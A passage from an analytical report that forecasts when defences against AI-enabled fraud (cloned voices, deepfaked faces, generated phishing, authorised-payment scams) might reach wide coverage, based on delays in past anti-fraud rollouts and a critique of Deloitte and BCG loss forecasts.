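The remaining defences assume that the voice may be fake. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, October 2026) reports an expert's advice that every family should agree on a safe word. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026), published the same week, describes the impersonation of a sheriff, and a safe word is no use against a caller the victim has never met. Calling back on a known number works in both cases. Seth describes a man of 67 in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees within an hour to help an acquaintance's relative in hospital. He then contacted the real acquaintance, who knew nothing about it. Contacting the acquaintance before paying would have saved the money.

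Banks can build that pause into the payment. Jagtiani and colleagues argue that delaying payments helps more than slightly better prediction, because criminals posing as executives can now obtain a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact, whereas older wire frauds took two or three days. The argument is sensible, but their main evidence is weak. They cite a 20% fall in British authorised push payment fraud cases in 2024, but UK Finance's later figures, which section 7 uses, show almost no change that year.

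### The dates so far

The table counts from January 2023. No defence in it has a measured effect, because no source tracks AI-enabled fraud for more than one year.

| Defence | First available | Years since emergence | Forcing date | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | February 2024 | 1 | February 2024 | All American robocalls in law; enforcement is rare |
| Proof of consent for voice cloning | By early 2025 | 2 at most | None | Two of six services tested in 2025 |
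| Detection of synthetic voice and video | By 2023 | 0 | None | Unknown |
| Content Credentials and watermarks | January 2022 | 1 before | September 2025 in China | One of eight platforms showed a mark in 2025 |
| Scam warnings during calls | November 2024 | 1 | None | Unknown; off by default at launch |
| Dropping voice recognition at banks | Any time | 0 | None | Unknown |

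## What the past delays predict for defences against AI-enabled fraud

No single forecast fits AI-enabled fraud, because different firms control the defences. Phone makers and carriers can act against a cloned voice, banks against a faked face, and mail services against a phishing message. The table divides the fraud into four problems and lists, for each, the past cases it most resembles and what would count as countering it at scale.

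| Fraud | Closest past cases | Countered at scale when |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices on the phone | Spoofed caller ID, cloned phones | Half of calls to mobile phones get a check, switched on, that warns the recipient or ends the call if the caller is an impostor |
| Faked faces in identity checks | Skimmed cards, colour-copied banknotes | Half of the accounts that people open remotely go through a check that a generated face cannot pass |
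| Generated phishing messages | Forged email senders | Reported losses from phishing and business email compromise fall two years running |
| Scams that end in a willing payment | Tricked payments in Britain | Half of consumer transfers go through banks that check the payee's name and bear part of the loss |

The phishing test uses losses because mail services already filter most messages, so a test of coverage would be too easy to pass.

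The forecasts below are this report's own calculations, based on the lags in section 8. Those lags come from only eight rollouts, and their median of 12 years shifts by several years when one start date changes.

### Cloned voices: the dates

Voice cloning and caller ID spoofing both present the victim with a false identity through a network that cannot check it. Carriers can digitally sign phone numbers, but nobody issues voices or keeps a register of them. The cloned phones of the 1990s also carried stolen identities, but the carriers lost money on them and so had a reason to act, whereas people who believe a cloned voice usually lose their own money.

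We can count the delay in countering AI-enabled fraud from March 2019, when the first reported voice-clone fraud on a company took place, or from January 2023, when cheap voice cloning became publicly available. We prefer 2023 (see Section 9).

Four of the eight past rollouts had a rule that made the defence compulsory for most of the firms concerned. The rules came 3, 12, 13 and 17 years after the fraud emerged. The same lags would put a rule for AI-enabled fraud in 2022, 2031, 2032 or 2036 if counted from 2019, and in 2026, 2035, 2036 or 2040 if counted from 2023. The earliest date in each list has passed without such a rule. The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices does not qualify because it binds callers and does not require any firm to check calls. The remaining dates run from 2031 to 2036 on the first count and from 2035 to 2040 on the second. There may also never be such a rule, since the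 other four rollouts had none.

Adding the median lag of 12 years puts half coverage in 2031 counting from the first start, 2019, and in 2035 counting from the second. The 2031 date doesn't account for the nearly eight years that have already passed since 2019, and no defence that meets the definition seems close to half coverage. The relevant comparison is therefore with past rollouts that were still short of half coverage after nearly eight years, which excludes the British and French chip cards, as they took four and five years. In section 8's survival estimate, 75% of rollouts were still short of half coverage at that age. The share first falls below half of that, 37.5%, at 16 years, when it drops to 30%. The median lag for these slower rollouts is therefore 16 years, which gives 2035 when counted from 2019.

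If the count starts in 2023, less than four years have passed. All eight past rollouts were still unfinished at that age, so the median stays at 12 years, which again gives 2035. The exact match is a coincidence, but the start date matters less once the forecast accounts for the years already passed.

The same method gives the chance that a defence reaches half coverage by a given year:

| By the end of | Counting from March 2019 | Counting from January 2023 |
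|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 25% |
| 2035 | 60% | 55% |
| 2040 | 60% | 70% |
| 2045 | 80% | 85% |

The first column is the same for 2035 and 2040 because no past rollout took between 16 and 22 years. With so few cases, the percentages are rough and the date ranges are wide. The middle half of the estimate runs from 2031 to 2041 on the first count and from 2028 to 2045 on the second.

The late end of the predicted range may be too early. It is based on signed phone calls, which section 8 treats as half covered after 22 years because 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026. But TransNexus's shares for the three signature grades that month (33.8%, 5.7% and 8.0%) add up to only 47.5%, possibly because some signatures arrive without a usable grade. If 47.5% is the right figure, call signing has not reached half coverage either.

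The forecast depends more on the choice of reference class than on the start date. The median lag was 10 years in the five rollouts where one body or a small group could set the timetable, and 22 years in the three where nobody could. Counting from 2023, those medians give 2033 and 2045. The right class for cloned voices depends on who builds the defence that works.

### Why a voice defence could come sooner

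Carriers needed years to agree on how to sign calls, but phone makers can send new software to their customers in months. A phone can also check a caller's identity by something more reliable than their voice.

*How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a feature that Google launched in June 2026. When a contact calls, their phone sends the user's phone a silent, encrypted confirmation. If none arrives, the user's phone checks with the contact's real phone whether it is making a call. If it is not, an on-screen warning advises the user to hang up. The check works the same way however convincing the fake voice is. The feature is on by default, and it uses RCS, an existing standard for text messages, so Google did not have to persuade carriers to build anything.

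The check works only when both people use Google's phone app, which limits its coverage. If a share *x* of phones has the app and people call one another at random, it protects *x*² of calls, so covering half of calls requires 71% of phones. iPhones make up more than half of American smartphones, so Google alone could cover less than a quarter of calls there. *Google rolls out fake call detection on Android phones* (SecurityBrief, 2026) reports that the rollout is also gradual, with Pixel phones first and Samsung's later. Lynch and colleagues say that they chose an open standard so that other manufacturers could adopt the check. If Apple did, decisions by two companies would bring it to most American smartphones, as in the fast cases. Otherwise, the United States would need another defence to reach half coverage.

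Stopping calls that falsely claim to come from a bank needs less cooperation, because each bank can protect its own customers whether or not other banks join, as each carrier's fingerprinting equipment did in the 1990s. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) explains that an Android phone can check with the bank's own app whether the bank is really calling, and end the call if it is not. A bank can also list numbers it never calls from, and the phone cuts off any call that shows one. Google began with Revolut, Itaú and Nubank, and Banco do Brasil had joined by October, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*. The check also blocks calls, whereas American carriers still seldom block unsigned ones. But it seems to depend on the number the caller displays, so a criminal who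 rents an ordinary number and says he works for the bank may get past it, as robocallers got past call signing.

A carrier can also act alone. Telecompaper's *Bell launches AI-powered spoofed call detection service* reports that Bell Canada is automatically turning on spoofed-call detection for its customers on both Android phones and iPhones. This avoids the problem of two incompatible handsets.

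The FCC's proposals of May 2026, which would make carriers refuse many unsigned calls, could also bring the forcing date forward. The related duties would start at least 12 months after a final rule. If the commission finished in 2027, they could start in 2028 or 2029, years before the ranges above. Carriers would check numbers rather than voices, but a voice clone is far less convincing from an unfamiliar number.

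### Why it could take longer

Checks that query another device only work when there is one to query. A caller who poses as a sheriff, a hospital or a friend of a friend is not in the victim's contacts and has no app on the victim's phone. The victim then has only the voice and the story to judge by, and software that listens for suspicious stories will miss some frauds and flag some honest calls.

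Nobody can recall an open model once it is released. BCG, a consultancy that advises banks, says people usually publish versions without the safeguards within days. In the 1990s Congress could outlaw the boxes that cloned phones, and a few manufacturers could build banknote detection into their copiers. Even old banknotes wear out, whereas a model on a criminal's hard disk will work as well in ten years as it does now.

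The attack may also change while the defence spreads. Calls through messaging apps do not cross the phone network, so neither call signing nor carriers' filters cover them. A fraudster who meets a warning on one route can try another the same afternoon. BCG describes groups of AI agents that would vary each attempt, learn which ones succeed and share the result. That is speculation so far, but phone fraudsters did the same by hand when they moved from tumbling to cloning and then to false subscriptions, and each change took a few years. Faster changes would do the most harm to a defence that needs a new standard every time.

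The arguments for an early date are strong for calls that claim to come from a contact or a bank, but weak for everything else. Defences against those calls could plausibly reach half coverage by about 2033, as in the faster class. A defence against calls from strangers looks more like caller ID, and 2045 is a plausible date for it.

### Faked faces

A bank that opens accounts online typically asks for a photo of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face. Fraudsters can attack this check with deepfakes much as they attacked magnetic stripes with skimmers, by copying data that the owner shows to many people. Chip cards solved the skimming problem with a secret key that never leaves the card. Banks can't use the same solution for new customers, because they have not yet given them anything that could hold a key, and a copied face can't be replaced. A passport chip helps,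 since a phone can read it and check the government's signature. The signature proves that the document is genuine, but the bank must still match the document to the person holding it.

Checks that look for flaws in the video resemble microprinting on banknotes, which stopped being useful when printers improved. They will need constant replacement.

Banks have stronger incentives to stop deepfakes at sign-up than companies have to stop cloned voices. A bank can change its sign-up process on its own, regulators already supervise it, and in Britain the bank that holds a criminal's account now pays half of the refund. This supports basing the forecast on the five faster rollouts. The consultancy Deloitte cites a report that deepfake incidents at financial technology firms rose by 700% in 2023, so the forecast can count from that year. The middle half of the faster rollouts took 5 to 12 years,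 which gives a range of 2028 to 2035, with a median of 2033.

American banks have less reason to hurry, because no federal rule makes them refund payments that customers were tricked into making. A criminal who cannot fake a face can also pay a real person to open the account, an old trick that no face check detects. Half coverage may therefore arrive on time but reduce fraud only a little. It may also go unnoticed, because banks do not publish how they check faces.

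### Generated phishing messages

Forged email is only a partial precedent, because it concerns the sender's address. Language models improve the text of a fraudulent email, which DMARC does not check. Filters that check the content therefore matter more, and the few companies that run the large mail services can improve these filters without waiting for millions of domain owners to act.

In the eight rollouts, the targeted fraud began to fall after a median of 9 years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the same delay would mean that AI-enabled fraud begins to fall in late 2031. But losses from business email compromise had not clearly fallen more than 20 years after forged mail became common, and a repeat of that would mean no fall before late 2042.

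Email deserves more weight than the average, because the victims are the same and many of them are badly prepared. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call firms that spend little on security "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government finding that only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and that 19% had trained staff in security during the previous year. This neglect was partly rational, because skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on targets that paid well, leaving most small firms alone. If AI makes attacks cheap, small firms become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone expect many to invest only after an attack has hurt them, as firms have done before.

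The research covers hacking in general, but a phisher who steals a password can get into the same unprotected accounts. Two-factor authentication has been on sale for decades, so the 40% figure shows how slowly firms adopt even a cheap defence.

Consumers may do better, because someone else installs the defence for them. Pogorelec reports that Google is adding a setting to its Messages app that uses a cloud model to check conversations with unknown senders for signs of a scam, and a model on the phone to check unfamiliar links before the user opens them. But users have to turn the setting on. Scam texts could become less profitable by the early 2030s if Google turns it on by default and other companies do the same. A lasting fall in email fraud against firms before 2040 would be faster than anything on record for that kind of fraud.

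### Scams that end in a willing payment

Britain has already passed the test in the table, so the question is how fast other countries can do the same. Britain's name check reached half coverage three years after Rabobank launched its own in 2017, and the euro area had a compulsory check after eight years. If the United States began now and also took three to eight years, it would match them between 2029 and 2034. That estimate is optimistic, because nine years have passed since Rabobank's launch and there is still no sign of an American rule.

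The comparison with the British case does not hold for romance and investment scams. A name check is no use against them, and automated agents could hold the long conversations these scams need with many victims at once.

BCG wrote that models could not yet run such a scam from beginning to end, but might within one or two years. That may already be out of date. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 12 hours. If that length has kept doubling every 5.5 months, Mozilla's rate for closed models, it would now be around 40 hours. Chatting with one victim for a month probably takes less work than that, though the estimate is based on software tasks, which are a poor test of whether a model can win someone's trust.

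Warnings and delays at the moment of payment remain useful against automated scams. ChannelNews' *Google Expands Android Scam Shield For Financial App Calls* describes an Android feature that shows a warning and makes users wait 30 seconds if they share their screen with a suspicious caller while a financial app is open. That pause may be enough to make someone question an urgent phone call, but it will do little to protect someone who has been in love with a chatbot for months.

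So countries that legislate soon can realistically reach half coverage by the early 2030s, but it would be wrong to expect total losses to fall as a result. In Britain, they had not fallen permanently by mid-2026.

### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

These dates would matter less if criminals had to wait for the technology. That wait is the adaptation buffer, and Toner argues that it will inevitably end. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly, and what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A rule that tried to keep a fixed capability out of reach would have to cover more and more people. To lengthen the buffer, Toner says, developers can delay the open release of risky capabilities, and researchers can forecast those capabilities earlier so that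 preparation starts sooner.

The gap between the best open-weight AI models and the best closed ones is now short. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that it has averaged four months since January 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) adds that it had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla estimates the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares release dates instead. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap for the best American open model was 177 days.

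Open-weight models take longer to catch up on some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer gap for hacking than Epoch AI's general estimate, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number doesn't show which skills it covers. None of these estimates measures voice cloning or persuasion, so three to seven months is a rough guide at best.

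Four months is only one thirty-sixth of the median past lag of 12 years, and even Britain's chip cards, the fastest rollout of the eight, took about twelve times as long. Suppose work on a defence starts the day a leading model gains the capability, and the defence takes 12 years to reach half coverage. Criminals would then have the tool for 140 of those 144 months. Doubling the buffer to eight months would cut their time by 3%, to 136 months. Keeping the four-month buffer but removing four years of argument about who should pay would cut it to 92 months.

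The calculation is too optimistic for two reasons. Past defences did not start on the day the capability appeared, and the calculation assumes that criminals cannot use the leading companies' own products. With voice cloning they could, because ElevenLabs sold it to the public. The gap between closed and open models gives defenders more time only where the closed model's safeguards hold.

A short buffer is still useful for defences that are ready in advance. Four months is long enough to send an update to phones, warn bank staff or lower a transfer limit, but not to write a standard or replace equipment. This favours Toner's second method. A forecast can come years before the capability, as the 1985 warning about colour copiers did, and the Treasury got its first security thread onto notes at about the time copied notes were becoming common. It would be sensible to start preparing defences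 now against scams run by AI agents, which are easy to foresee and not yet known to be routine.

Banks can also use the leading models before criminals get something as good, as BCG recommends, but slow approval removes this advantage. If a bank takes nine months to approve a new model and open models are four months behind the leading ones, the bank's model will be five months behind those its attackers can download.

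Toner does not promise that any of this will be enough, and says explicitly that it may not be if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together.

### Adapting society as well as the models

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the available measures by where they act in a chain of events. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to further damage. Measures aimed at the first two steps change the model or who can have it. The paper calls measures aimed at the other three "adaptation" and divides them into avoidance, defence and remedy. It compares the two kinds of measure to climate policy, where countries both cut emissions and build flood defences.

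A call in a cloned voice would sort like this:

| Link in the chain | Type of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development and spread of voice cloning | Changing the capability or access to it | Proof that the speaker consented |
| A criminal makes the call | Avoidance | Prosecution; identity checks on people who rent phone numbers |
| The victim believes it and pays | Defence | A warning on the phone; a name check at the bank |
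| The victim's savings are gone | Remedy | A refund |

The categories overlap in practice. A refund is a remedy, but the British rule also worked as a defence because it gave banks a reason to stop fraud. Liability is the best example in the record of one measure acting at several links.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle in which a society repeatedly assesses the risks, finds responses, then puts them in place and measures whether they work. For AI-enabled fraud the last step is the weakest, because nobody publishes the coverage of most defences in section 9 and only one year of loss figures exists.

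The framework sorts measures but does not predict how long they take, and its precedents suggest that societies do adapt, but slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades after its harms were widely understood. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on the same ideas, cites road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all helped.

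In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting access to models can gain a few months at most, so governments should invest in resilience. They say governments have not done so because resilience needs many decision-makers to work together, which the American government is bad at, while giving orders to a handful of AI companies is quick and satisfying.

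The fraud record supports both halves of the argument. Defences that waited for thousands of separate firms were the slowest of the eight. But the record also suggests a way round this, because some downstream measures need only a few organisations to act. Two companies control most phone software, a handful of mail services filter most email, and one regulator could bind every British bank. Adaptation through those bodies could be as fast as in the faster cases, which would not be possible by advising every small business to improve its security.

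### Forecasts of AI fraud losses

The most prominent forecast of what the delay might cost comes from Deloitte, and Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* reported it in June 2024. Deloitte predicted that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. It gave each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud a risk score and assumed growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, using past trends and its own specialists' judgement. The starting figure is almost all the internet crime losses the FBI counted in 2023, so the $40 billion covers fraud of every kind, not only AI fraud. The stated growth of 32% a year would lead to about $37 billion rather than $40 billion.

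The total has stayed close to this path so far. Growth of 32% a year implies $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI counted $20.9 billion, which PPC Land reports was up 26% on the year before. The total would now have to grow 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027. Two more years of 26% growth would bring it to $33 billion.

The evidence that AI caused the growth is much weaker. The FBI linked $893 million in losses to AI, about a tenth of the roughly $8.6 billion rise between Deloitte's 2023 figure and the FBI's 2025 figure. The FBI surely misses some AI-enabled fraud, but it would have to miss most of it for Deloitte's explanation to hold. Deloitte's total could still turn out to be roughly right even if its explanation is wrong.

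Its email forecast looks worse. In the aggressive scenario, losses from AI-enabled email fraud could reach about $11.5 billion by 2027. The FBI counted $3 billion in losses from all business email compromise in 2025, with or without AI, so losses would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach $11.5 billion a year.

BCG's forecast is harder to score. It estimates that once agents can run whole scams, the cost of running them could fall by 90% or more and the number of successful ones could at least double. It gives no year for the doubling and does not publish its calculation. If an attempt costs a tenth as much, the same budget pays for ten times as many attempts, so if successes only doubled, each attempt would work a fifth as often. BCG does not discuss this drop. Perhaps it expects banks to stop most of the extra attempts, or criminals to run out of gullible victims.

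Both firms sell advice to the banks they are warning, both end their reports by telling banks to spend more on defences, and neither loses anything by guessing too high. Their forecasts may still be right, and Deloitte's total has held up better than a sceptic might have expected in 2024.
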